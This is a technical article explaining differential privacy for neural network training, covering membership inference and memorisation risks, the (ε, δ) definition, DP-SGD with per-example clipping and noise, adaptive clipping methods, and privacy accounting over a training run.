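# Differential privacy for neural network training

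## What differential privacy promises about a trained network

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any single item of data can change the output of a computation. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition in 2006 with statistical databases in mind, and developers have since applied it to neural networks trained on medical histories, private messages and photographs. A developer who trains a network this way can prove that it would probably have come out much the same if any one training record had been left out. Two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), give the strength of this guarantee.

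Ordinary training gives no such assurance. In an attack called membership inference, someone who already holds a patient's file can check how well a network predicts it, compare that with networks trained without the file, and conclude that the patient was in the training set. If the training set came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals the patient's diagnosis. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters to run a strong version of this attack. It clearly beat guessing, but when the models saw each text only once, as is common in large training runs, its score stayed below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training a small model on two passes over half as much text, instead of one pass over all of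 it, raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

A network can also reproduce a record outright. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so completely that the book's first few words were enough to extract almost the whole text. Shorter matches are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a capable model can also guess predictable text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had the model OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens (words or pieces of words). It produced the exact continuation for passages outside its training data about 24% as often as for passages inside it. For privacy,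 only reproduction that depends on the record having been in the training data counts as memorisation.

That dependence enters through gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. A network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on an example, and the gradient of the loss is a vector, with one entry per weight, pointing in the direction that increases the loss fastest. At each update, the algorithm takes a random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. It repeats this thousands of times. The ordinary procedure doesn't limit how much one unusual example can change the weights. DP-SGD, the standard private version, limits this influence by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise.

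### The definition

Two training sets are *adjacent* if they differ in one record, the unit that the guarantee protects: an image with its label, a sequence of tokens, or everything that one user contributed. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016), which gave DP-SGD its familiar form, defines adjacent sets as differing by the addition or removal of one image with its label. Other work defines them as differing by the replacement of one record with another. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so the same ε does not give quite the same guarantee under both conventions.

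Let M be a randomised training algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a network. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

S can be any collection of networks, such as all those that complete a certain sentence with Maria's phone number. If we ignore δ, adding Maria's record to the data can multiply the chance of getting a network in S by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and because D and D′ can trade places, it can also divide that chance by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 7.4 at ε = 2 and 2,981 at ε = 8. Raising ε from 2 to 8 therefore makes the factor about 400 times larger, not four times larger as people new to ε often assume.

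The probabilities here come only from the algorithm's random draws. The data are fixed, and the inequality must hold even for the worst pair of datasets. Differential privacy is therefore a property of the training procedure, and inspecting one finished set of weights cannot establish it.

The guarantee can become meaningless if the additive term δ is too large. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives the example of a procedure that tosses a coin and, on heads, publishes one record picked at random from the N in the dataset. Any given record is published with probability 1/(2N), so replacing it changes the probability of any outcome by at most that much, and the procedure satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/(2N). For a million records, δ is only 0.0000005, yet the procedure publishes someone's full record half the time. For this reason, δ should be well below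 1/N. A common choice in machine learning is $1/N^{c}$ for some c greater than 1, while theorists often ask for a far smaller δ.

### Noise, and how guarantees combine

To meet the definition, an algorithm has to hide the largest difference that one record could make. For a numerical computation f, that difference is the *sensitivity*,

$$S_f=\max_{D,\,D'\ \text{adjacent}}\lVert f(D)-f(D')\rVert_2 ,$$

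the greatest distance between the results on two adjacent datasets. If f is the average salary of n people and every salary lies between zero and a cap B, replacing one person moves the average by at most B/n. Without the cap the sensitivity has no limit, and the same is true of gradients, which is why private training clips them.

The *Gaussian mechanism* releases f(D) plus normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is σ times the sensitivity. For ε below 1, a standard result shows that $\sigma=\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$ is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 9.7, so the noise has a standard deviation nearly ten times the most one record can contribute. This hides a single record but is tolerable in a sum over many thousands. The formula also gives somewhat more noise than necessary. In a salary example from ICLR Blogposts' *Building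 Blocks of Differentially Private Training*, a textbook formula requires noise with a standard deviation of 1,051 on the reported average, but a numerical calculation shows that 806 gives the same guarantee.

Gaussian noise cannot achieve δ = 0, because the ratio between the two probabilities grows without bound in the tails. But the failures that δ covers here are much milder than those in the coin-toss procedure. The logarithm of the ratio, known as the privacy loss, follows a bell curve, so when it exceeds ε, it usually does so only slightly. The pair (ε, δ) alone does not distinguish Gaussian noise from the coin-toss procedure.

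Training uses the data repeatedly, and *composition* is the rule for adding up the privacy loss. If each of k steps is (ε, δ)-differentially private, all of them together are (kε, kδ)-differentially private, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. This sum overstates the loss for a long run, because some steps happen to yield evidence that a record is present and others evidence that it is absent, and these partly cancel. For small ε, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of k if we accept a slightly larger δ, and the software that computes ε for a real run gives a tighter bound still.

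*Post-processing* does not weaken the guarantee. Once a private algorithm has produced a network, anyone may compress it, fine-tune it on unrelated data, sample text from it or attack it, and the results have the same ε and δ as long as nobody uses the private records again. This is because each set of final results corresponds to a set of networks, or to a random choice among such sets, and the privacy inequality already holds for every set of networks.

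The promise for one record also implies a weaker one for several, called *group privacy*. Suppose two datasets differ in k records. Change the records one at a time, and apply the definition at each step. Every step multiplies the bound by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another δ, and the later steps multiply the δ terms already there. At the end of the chain, ε has become kε and δ has become

$$\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right)\delta\;\le\;k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta .$$

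The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of records k grows. Most practitioners would regard ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ as a respectable guarantee for a single record. For five records together, the factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000 and δ rises to 0.0034. For eight records, δ exceeds 1, and the inequality then holds for any training algorithm because no probability can exceed 1.

### What an attacker can achieve

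The definition assumes a powerful attacker. Abadi and colleagues assume the attacker knows the full training procedure and the final weights, because developers ship models to phones, where anyone can take them apart. They also allow for an attacker who controls some or all of the other training records, which could happen with crowdsourced data. The usual analysis of DP-SGD also covers an attacker who sees the weights after every update. Vadhan adds that there is no limit on the attacker's computing power or side information. The attacker must not know whether the target record was used or which random numbers the algorithm drew. Most real attackers are far more limited. For example, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) considers people who can only send prompts to a model trained on health records. The guarantee also covers these weaker attackers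 because differential privacy is preserved under post-processing.

Let this attacker try membership inference. Whatever the method, it comes down to a set S of networks for which the attacker answers "yes, the record was in the training data". The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance of landing in S when the record was there, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance of landing in S when it was not. Putting these into the definition gives a bound based on false alarms:

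$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR}+\delta .$$

Applying the definition to the networks outside S, with the two datasets exchanged, gives a companion bound based on missed members:

$$1-\mathrm{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{TPR})+\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that requiring these two bounds to hold for every adjacent pair and every possible S is equivalent to the original definition, so ε can be read directly as a limit on attacks.

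Low false positive rates (FPRs) matter most, because an attacker who wrongly identifies half the non-members as members has learned little about anyone. At an FPR of 0.1%, ignoring δ, the bounds are as follows.

| ε | Bound from false alarms | Bound from missed members | Highest TPR allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 63% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 86% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% | 99.8% | 40% |
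| 8 | none (298%) | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 2, the attacker can identify at most about 7 in every 1,000 members. Those few identifications could still be fairly reliable, because if half of all candidates were members, up to 88% of the people flagged would be members. At ε = 8, the false-alarm bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attack, and the missed-member bound allows an almost perfect one.

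A guarantee can permit such an attack even if none exists. A training run satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and reporting only one discards most of what the analysis established. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the settings of a large private image classifier. Going by the single ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could catch up to 99.95% of members, but the full curve for the same run caps the figure at 61%. A large ε is therefore best read as a weak proof of privacy, and experiments are needed to measure how much such models actually leak.

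The bound on membership attacks also limits attacks that try to recover the contents of a record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) shows that, for the same kind of strong attacker, attempts to identify the person behind a record, infer a hidden attribute, or reconstruct the record can succeed no more often than the best possible membership attack. These limits are also weak at large ε. At ε near 10, the theory can allow an attacker to infer an attribute with more than 99% accuracy in the worst case.

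### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose a network trained on medical records learns that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that Mary smokes consults it and raises her premiums. Dwork (2011) uses this case to distinguish harming someone from violating their privacy. The finding harms Mary, but her premiums would have gone up whether or not her record was in the data. Differential privacy limits only the difference that her record makes, so by that measure nobody has violated her privacy. Dwork and Roth (2013), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, point out that the finding may also help a smoker, who learns of the risk and enrols in a programme to quit.

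Mary may want a stronger guarantee, such as the one the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977, under which access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* that this standard is unattainable in general, and a variant of the proof applies even to people who are not in the database. To be useful, a study of smokers has to teach something about smokers, which includes Mary.

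It can be hard to tell from outside whether a neural network has memorised a person's data or learned a general pattern. If a health-record model outputs a patient's depression diagnosis when given their prescriptions, it may have memorised that patient's record or only learned what those drugs treat. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) describes an audit that tried to distinguish the two in one such model. Attempts to reconstruct a patient's history succeeded about as well for people outside the training data as for people in it, which suggests the model was drawing on general clinical knowledge. The auditors also planted randomly assigned labels in patients' records. No medical pattern could predict these labels, so any trace of them had to come from memorisation, and the audit detected a weak trace across the group. Differential privacy would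 limit the retention of such labels while leaving the clinical knowledge intact. Because it limits what a model retains about any individual, it is unsuitable when the aim is to find a particular person in the data, such as a candidate for a drug trial.

The other large gap in protection is for secrets that appear in more than one record. If each email is a record and a phone number appears in fifty of them, the number is covered only by the group privacy guarantee with k = 50, which is worthless at any ε in common use. Abadi and colleagues say that protection declines gracefully for correlated records, which is true for a handful of records at a small ε but otherwise overstates the protection. A developer can partly fix this by treating all of a user's data as one record, so that fifty emails from the same sender count once, but a number mentioned by fifty different people still appears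 in fifty records.

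## One training step: clipping each gradient and adding noise

Training a deep network as usual and then applying the Gaussian mechanism to its finished weights is generally impractical. The noise has to be proportional to the furthest that one record could have moved the weights, and there is generally no useful bound on that distance. An extra record in an early batch changes the weights slightly, which changes every later gradient, and after thousands of steps the weights may be very different from those of a run without that record. Abadi and colleagues rejected this approach because noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. It does work for simpler models whose loss is convex (bowl-shaped), such as logistic regression. Wu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, bounded the distance for such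 losses, ran ordinary gradient descent and added noise once at the end. Even for these models, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, report that well-tuned training with noisy gradients gives better results.

A single gradient is much easier to control, because the training code can measure its length and shorten it. Ponomareva and colleagues trace the idea to 2013, when Song and colleagues added noise to the gradients of linear classifiers. The method needed no clipping because those gradients have a known maximum length. In 2014, Bassily and colleagues accounted for the random choice of each batch, which strengthens the guarantee and allows many more steps for the same ε. Abadi and colleagues brought the method to deep networks in 2016 and added clipping because the gradients of deep networks have no known maximum length.

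### The algorithm

One update of DP-SGD, for a network with weights θ and a training set of N records, goes as follows.

1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability q (Poisson subsampling). The expected batch size is B = qN.
2. For each record i in the batch, compute the gradient $g_i$ of the loss on that record alone.
3. If $g_i$ is longer than the clipping norm C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction: $\bar g_i = g_i/\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert/C)$.
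4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. To every coordinate of the sum, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by B.
7. Move the weights against the result, scaled by the learning rate η.

In one line,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big).$$

Adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C, so the sensitivity is C, and steps 3 to 5 are the Gaussian mechanism applied to a sum of gradients. (If adjacent datasets differ by a replacement, the sensitivity is 2C.) Because the noise grows in proportion to C, the choice of C doesn't affect ε, which depends on σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. Everything after step 5 is post-processing, so a developer can feed the noisy gradient to another optimiser, such as Adam.

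Step 6 divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether the target record was drawn, and no noise is added to hide it. Step 5 must add noise to every weight's gradient, even when that gradient is zero. In a language model, for example, a table holds one row of weights per word, and a sentence produces gradients only in the rows for its own words. If the code skipped the other rows to save time, anyone watching the updates could see which words the batch contained.

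### A worked step

In a network with only two weights, with C = 1 and σ = 1, a batch of three records might have gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2), whose lengths are 5, 0.5 and 2. Clipping shrinks the first to (0.6, 0.8), leaves the second unchanged and shrinks the third to (0, −1). The clipped gradients add up to (0.9, 0.2), and their mean is about (0.3, 0.07).

The true mean is (1.1, 0.8). The clipped mean is less than a quarter as long and points about 24 degrees away from it. A higher learning rate can make up for the lost length but can't correct the direction. The direction changed because clipping shortened the first gradient by four-fifths and the third by only half. The third therefore has too much influence on the mean, and it pulls the second weight in the opposite direction from the first.

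The next step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. The clipped sum is only (0.9, 0.2), so the noise gives the first coordinate the wrong sign 18% of the time and the second 42% of the time. Suppose the batch instead has 3,000 records, a thousand with each of the three gradients. The clipped sum is then (900, 200), while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by 3,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate of the mean to about 0.0003. In general, it is σC/B. The 24-degree turn from clipping is unchanged, because a larger batch reduces the noise in the mean but not the bias.

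Noise is a bigger problem in real networks than in this one because every weight receives its own noise. With a million weights, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000, and the sum of 3,000 clipped gradients has a length of 3,000 only if they all point the same way. Using a larger batch from the same dataset raises the sampling rate, which raises ε unless σ rises too.

### Why the algorithm clips before it averages

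Ordinary training often clips gradients too, to stop an occasional huge gradient from destabilising the run, but it usually clips the average of the batch, which gives very little privacy. Suppose a fourth record with gradient (300, −400) joins the batch of three. Without it, the average is (1.1, 0.8), which clips to (0.81, 0.59). With it, the average is about (76, −99), which clips to (0.61, −0.80), so the second weight moves in the opposite direction.

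Clipping the average limits the length of the update, but a single extreme record can still determine its direction. In the worst case, that record reverses the update, changing it by 2C regardless of batch size. If the algorithm clips each gradient before averaging, the same record adds (0.6, −0.8) to the sum and moves the mean of a 3,000-record batch by 1/3,000. Hiding a change of 2C would take 6,000 times as much noise as hiding this smaller change.

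Some software saves time and memory by averaging the gradients within small groups of examples, called microbatches, and clipping each average instead of each gradient. The sum then contains fewer clipped vectors for the same amount of noise, and Ponomareva and colleagues warn that the model tends to perform worse.

The sensitivity bound also assumes that each gradient depends on only one record. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, violates this assumption because it rescales each internal value using that value's mean and variance across the batch. Removing one record can therefore change all the other gradients. Clipping still caps their lengths at C, but each could reverse direction, so the sum could move by almost 2BC instead of C. The layer also stores running averages of these statistics in the finished model without adding noise to them. Developers of private models usually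 replace it with layer or group normalisation, which compute the mean and variance within a single example.

### Choosing the clipping norm

Clipping bias can last through a whole run. Suppose a model has a single weight θ, the training data has three records with the values 0, 0 and 9, and the loss on each record is half the squared distance between θ and its value. Ordinary gradient descent settles at the mean, 3, where the gradients 3, 3 and −6 cancel. Clipping with C = 1 changes these gradients to 1, 1 and −1, which no longer cancel, so θ falls to 0.5, where the clipped gradients 0.5, 0.5 and −1 do. More data in the same proportions would not correct this, and neither would removing the noise. θ settles at C/2 for any C up to 6, so C must be at least 6 for θ to settle at the mean. But raising C from 1 to 6 also adds six times as much noise.

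Clipping may bias real gradients less. The bias here arises because two small gradients lie on one side and a large one on the other. If gradients are spread symmetrically around their mean, the errors from clipping largely cancel. Chen and colleagues (2020), cited by Ponomareva and colleagues, proved that DP-SGD converges under such symmetry and found nearly symmetric gradients in image classifiers trained on two standard datasets, MNIST and CIFAR. Theory for asymmetric gradients has lagged behind practice. Proofs that clipped training converges with high probability typically let C grow with the number of steps, whereas private training usually keeps it fixed. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (Vatan Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training with a fixed clipping norm.

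Developers mostly choose C by rules of thumb, which differ. Abadi and colleagues suggest the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training, which would clip about half of them. The tutorial from ICLR Blogposts picks C = 30 for a small digit classifier because about 95% of its gradients are shorter than 32, but says a smaller C may work better. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend training with clipping but no noise, trying values of C spaced by powers of ten, and keeping the smallest one that barely reduces accuracy, since a larger C would add more noise with almost no reduction in bias.

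The choice of C is less delicate if the developer tunes the learning rate along with it. In an image-classification experiment by Kurakin and colleagues (2022), which Ponomareva and colleagues reproduce, the accuracy of private training stayed at 11–12% as C rose from 0.001 to 1, provided that the learning rate fell from 8,000 to 8. Accuracy dropped to about 9% at C = 10 and below 1% at C = 100. When C is smaller than every gradient's length, halving it halves both the clipped gradients and the noise, so doubling the learning rate restores the same step. Once C exceeds all the gradients' lengths, raising it further only adds noise.

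*On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) shows that reusing the same C and batch size across tasks can hurt performance, especially when moving between loose and tight privacy or between large and small compute budgets. Searching for new values each time takes a lot of compute, and a search on the private data reveals information about that data that the ε of the final run does not cover. The cleanest solution is to tune on similar public data.

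### Letting the norm adjust itself

One partial remedy is to give each layer its own clipping threshold, so that large gradients in one layer don't force the algorithm to shrink all the others. Abadi and colleagues clipped each layer at 4 in their digit-recognition experiments. With two such layers, one record can move the full gradient by up to √(4² + 4²), about 5.7, and the noise must be scaled to that total. Per-layer clipping makes no additional queries to the data, so it uses no extra privacy budget once the noise is scaled this way, but the developer has more thresholds to choose.

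Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, let C follow a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, usually the median. They worked in federated learning, where phones train on their own data and send weight changes to a server, so a record is everything belonging to one user. Each phone also sends one bit, which is 1 if its update was no longer than C. The server computes a noisy fraction b̃ of unclipped updates and compares it with the target γ:

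$$C\leftarrow C\cdot\exp\big(-0.2\,(\tilde b-\gamma)\big).$$

With γ = 0.5, if 80% of updates have norms below C, the rule lowers C by about 6%. If none do, C rises by about 10% per round, or more than tenfold in 25 rounds. Starting too low is therefore fairly harmless, while starting too high can swamp the model with noise in the first rounds.

The bits are private information, so this method uses a little extra privacy budget. With 100 users per round, Andrew and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the count of unclipped updates, and need only 0.5% more noise on the updates themselves to keep the overall guarantee unchanged. At noise levels where accuracy was just beginning to fall, clipping at the median did as well as the best fixed C chosen in hindsight on five of six tasks. The researchers calculated that a guarantee of ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁹ would require a population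 of a million users, with between 570 and 8,550 of them in every round, depending on the task. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a carefully tuned fixed C usually performs just as well, so the main benefit of this method is less tuning.

Setting C to the median gradient length doesn't remove clipping bias. In the example with values 0, 0 and 9, the median length is θ when θ is small and positive, so the clipped gradients are θ, θ and −θ. Training pushes θ towards 0, C shrinks too, and the record with value 9 has no lasting influence. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) proves that quantile clipping has a bias similar to that of a constant threshold, and *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that changing the quantile during training can control it. A higher quantile clips less but requires more noise. *Mitigating Disparate Impact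 of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) links a shrinking C to worse results for minority groups.

Other methods avoid the extra query by reusing information that has already been privatized. AdaClip (described in *DP-MacAdam*, 2026) subtracts a running estimate of the mean gradient, divides each coordinate by its own scale, clips, adds noise and then reverses the transformation. Coordinates that vary little then receive little noise. *GeoClip* (Gilani and Tasnim, 2025) also accounts for correlations between coordinates. It learns the transformation from noisy gradients that training has already released, which is post-processing and so adds no privacy loss. It reports better results than earlier adaptive methods on tabular and image data.

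*SlaClip* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures gradient lengths within the ordinary noisy sum. When a gradient is shorter than C, SlaClip adds extra coordinates that record roughly how long it is, while keeping the total length within C. In the worked step, (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so the extra coordinates can have a combined length of up to 0.87 before the total reaches 1. Summed over the batch and covered by the same Gaussian noise, these coordinates give an approximate distribution of gradient lengths, which the algorithm uses to adjust both C and the share of gradients it aims to clip. Because the extended vector is never longer than C, the privacy guarantee is the same as for plain DP-SGD. Zou and colleagues report the best or second-best accuracy among private methods in every setting they tested, and less sensitivity to the starting value of C.

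*When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the clipping threshold C using the network's weights rather than gradient lengths. At regular intervals, the method examines one weight matrix and estimates how quickly the largest eigenvalues of its correlation matrix tail off, a statistic that earlier work had linked to how well a network is trained. It then raises or lowers C to keep this statistic near 4. Because the weights are already private, this adjustment also uses no extra privacy budget. The method beat a fixed C on image and tabular data at matched privacy budgets but was only competitive with other adaptive methods. The published algorithm divides by the actual batch size, which the standard proof does not cover.

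Other groups need to test improvements of this kind. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) re-ran a range of published techniques for private training and found that some still worked well outside their original conditions, while others did worse.

### Doing without a threshold, and repairing the bias

Since a small C and a high learning rate can stand in for each other, the algorithm can dispense with C as a separate setting. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Clipping*, rescale every gradient to nearly the same length, whether it was long or short. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) gives the rule as

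$$\bar g=\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert+r},$$

where r is a small positive constant. The result is always shorter than 1, so the algorithm adds noise with standard deviation σ and the guarantee is the same as for ordinary clipping at C = 1. Automatic clipping spends no extra budget.

It does change which examples matter. With r = 0.01, the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) from the worked step both come out close to (0.6, 0.8), although the first was ten times as long. A very short gradient, perhaps from an example that the network already handles well, can grow a hundredfold. Xia and colleagues (2023) proposed a different rule, DP-PSAC, that multiplies each gradient by

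$$\frac{C}{\lVert g\rVert+\dfrac{r}{\lVert g\rVert+r}} .$$

For long gradients, this is almost the same as automatic clipping, but as a gradient's length approaches zero, the multiplier approaches C instead of 1/r. So with C = 1, very short gradients stay short. The rule keeps the same bound on length, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee either.

Neither rule eliminates bias. In the example with values 0, 0 and 9, automatic clipping with r = 0.01 leaves θ at about 0.01, further from the correct answer of 3 than a fixed C = 1 does. Error feedback addresses the bias directly by keeping a running total of what clipping has cut off and adding part of it to each later update. In the worked step, clipping removed (2.4, 3.2) from the first gradient and (0, −1) from the third, and both remainders go into the total. Ignoring noise, training can now stop only when the update is zero and the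 total has stopped changing. The total changes by the difference between the true average gradient and the update, so the true average gradient must then also be zero. In the three-value example, this happens only at θ = 3.

However, error feedback complicates the privacy analysis. The running total contains unclipped, noiseless gradients, so the developer must keep it secret and clip whatever the algorithm feeds back from it. One record can also influence many updates after the batch in which it appeared, which the usual step-by-step analysis does not account for. The developer needs a separate proof that covers this influence, and extra noise to keep ε the same.

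## Adding up the privacy cost over a training run

A privacy accountant is a procedure that computes ε and δ for a whole training run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. Abadi and colleagues give an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and T = 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data. Depending on the accountant, the ε computed for this run ranges from 0.94 to about 220, even though the training and its actual privacy are the same. Most of these figures are upper bounds that overstate the privacy loss by different amounts, but the lowest comes from an approximation that can understate it.

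### Why a random batch protects more than the full dataset

Suppose first that each step of this run uses the entire dataset as its batch. One record can change the sum of clipped gradients by up to C, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4C. An exact calculation for the Gaussian mechanism gives ε ≈ 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for one step. That is respectable, but 10,000 such steps would have a combined ε of about 418.

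With Poisson subsampling, the record misses the batch 99% of the time, and the step then behaves exactly as if the record were not in the dataset at all. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of the step's output without the record and $P_1$ its distribution when the record is in the batch. The actual distribution is the mixture $P=(1-q)P_0+qP_1$. If the full-dataset step is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then for any set S of outputs

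$$P(S)\le(1-q)P_0(S)+q\big(e^{\varepsilon}P_0(S)+\delta\big)=\big(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big)P_0(S)+q\delta .$$

The sampled step therefore has the smaller parameters

$$\varepsilon'=\ln\big(1+q(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big),\qquad \delta'=q\delta ,$$

and the inequality with the two datasets exchanged needs nothing larger. In the example, ε falls from 0.93 to 0.015 and δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. This effect has the name *amplification by subsampling*.

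For small ε, the formula is close to multiplying ε by q. For large ε, it reduces ε by a much smaller factor. At q = 0.01, for example, a step with ε = 8 still has ε′ = 3.4. Random batches can't make up for too little noise, because a record is badly exposed whenever it enters a batch. The formula also requires that the attacker not learn who was in each batch, and that batches be sampled randomly in the way the proof assumes. Software that shuffles the data and cuts it into batches does not meet this second condition.

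### The privacy loss as a random variable

Better accounting starts from the individual outputs of a step. For an output o, the privacy loss is

$$L=\ln\frac{P(o)}{P_0(o)},\qquad o\sim P ,$$

the logarithm of how much more likely o is with the record than without it. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes it as the actual ε for one particular output. It is random because the output is random, and a negative value means that the output is evidence against the record's presence.

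A step's output has as many coordinates as the network has weights, but only the component along the record's own gradient carries information about it. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, show that the worst case therefore reduces to a single number t, measured in units of C. It has standard deviation σ, and its mean is 1 if the record is in the batch and 0 if it is not. The privacy loss is

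$$L(t)=\ln\Big(1-q+q\,e^{(2t-1)/(2\sigma^2)}\Big).$$

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger network has the same ε at the same settings, even though the added noise may hurt its performance more. If t is 9, two standard deviations above 1, a step that used the whole dataset would have a loss of 0.53, but with q = 0.01 the loss is only 0.007. No single step in this run can have a loss below −0.01, but there is no upper limit.

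The distribution of L determines the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs through

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;1-e^{\varepsilon-L})\big].$$

An output whose privacy loss barely exceeds ε adds almost none of its probability to δ, while an output that could only have come from a dataset containing the record adds all of it. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) note in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that keeping the loss within ε with probability 1 − δ is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary.

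The losses of successive steps add up because the ratio for a sequence of outputs is the product of the ratios for each output. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, prove that accountants can treat the losses as independent even though each update depends on the earlier ones. In the example, the loss of one step has a mean of about 0.000003 and a standard deviation of about 0.0025. Over 10,000 steps, the mean grows to 0.03. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 0.25. A total loss of 0.95 would be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean.

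Adding up the ε values of the 10,000 steps instead gives a total of about 220. Each step needs an ε of about 0.022, nearly nine times the standard deviation of its privacy loss, to cover its own rare bad outcomes. The total would describe a run in which every step had an extremely unlucky outcome in the same direction.

### Strong composition

Strong composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan published in 2010, was the first substantial improvement. It allows for the cancellation between steps but still describes each step by a single pair. If every step is (ε, δ)-differentially private, then k steps together have

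$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),\qquad \delta_{\text{total}}=k\delta+\delta' ,$$

for any δ′ above zero that the developer chooses. The first term grows with the square root of k and covers the random fluctuations. The second covers the mean loss, which accumulates in proportion to k.

Abadi and colleagues report ε = 9.34 for the example run under strong composition. This figure can be reproduced almost exactly by giving half of δ to δ′, using the textbook formula for Gaussian noise to get ε = 1.46 for a step on its batch, and multiplying by q to get 0.0146. The two terms are then 7.2 and 2.1. But multiplying by q is only an approximation, and not a very good one at ε = 1.46. With the exact amplification formula and an exact calculation of the Gaussian step, strong composition gives about 17, so the published comparison, if anything,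 made the older method look better than it is.

The main weakness is using a single (ε, δ) pair to describe each step. Gopi and colleagues point out that choosing any one pair from a Gaussian step's curve makes the final result worse than it needs to be. Mironov (2017) notes in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that each application of the theorem produces a new range of pairs, so applying it repeatedly multiplies the choices. Even a perfect composition rule for pairs wouldn't recover the lost information. Kairouz and colleagues found the optimal rule for identical steps, but it is optimal only if nothing is known about a step except its ε and δ. When the steps have different parameters, computing that optimum exactly is #P-complete, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it.

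### Moments and Rényi divergences

The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues keeps more of the distribution. For each positive λ it records the log moment

$$K(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda L}\big].$$

A large λ gives more weight to large losses. Since the losses of different steps behave like independent terms in a sum, their log moments add, and T identical steps have a log moment of T·K(λ). Markov's inequality turns this into a bound on the tail:

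$$\Pr[L_{\text{total}}\ge\varepsilon]\le e^{T K(\lambda)-\lambda\varepsilon}.$$

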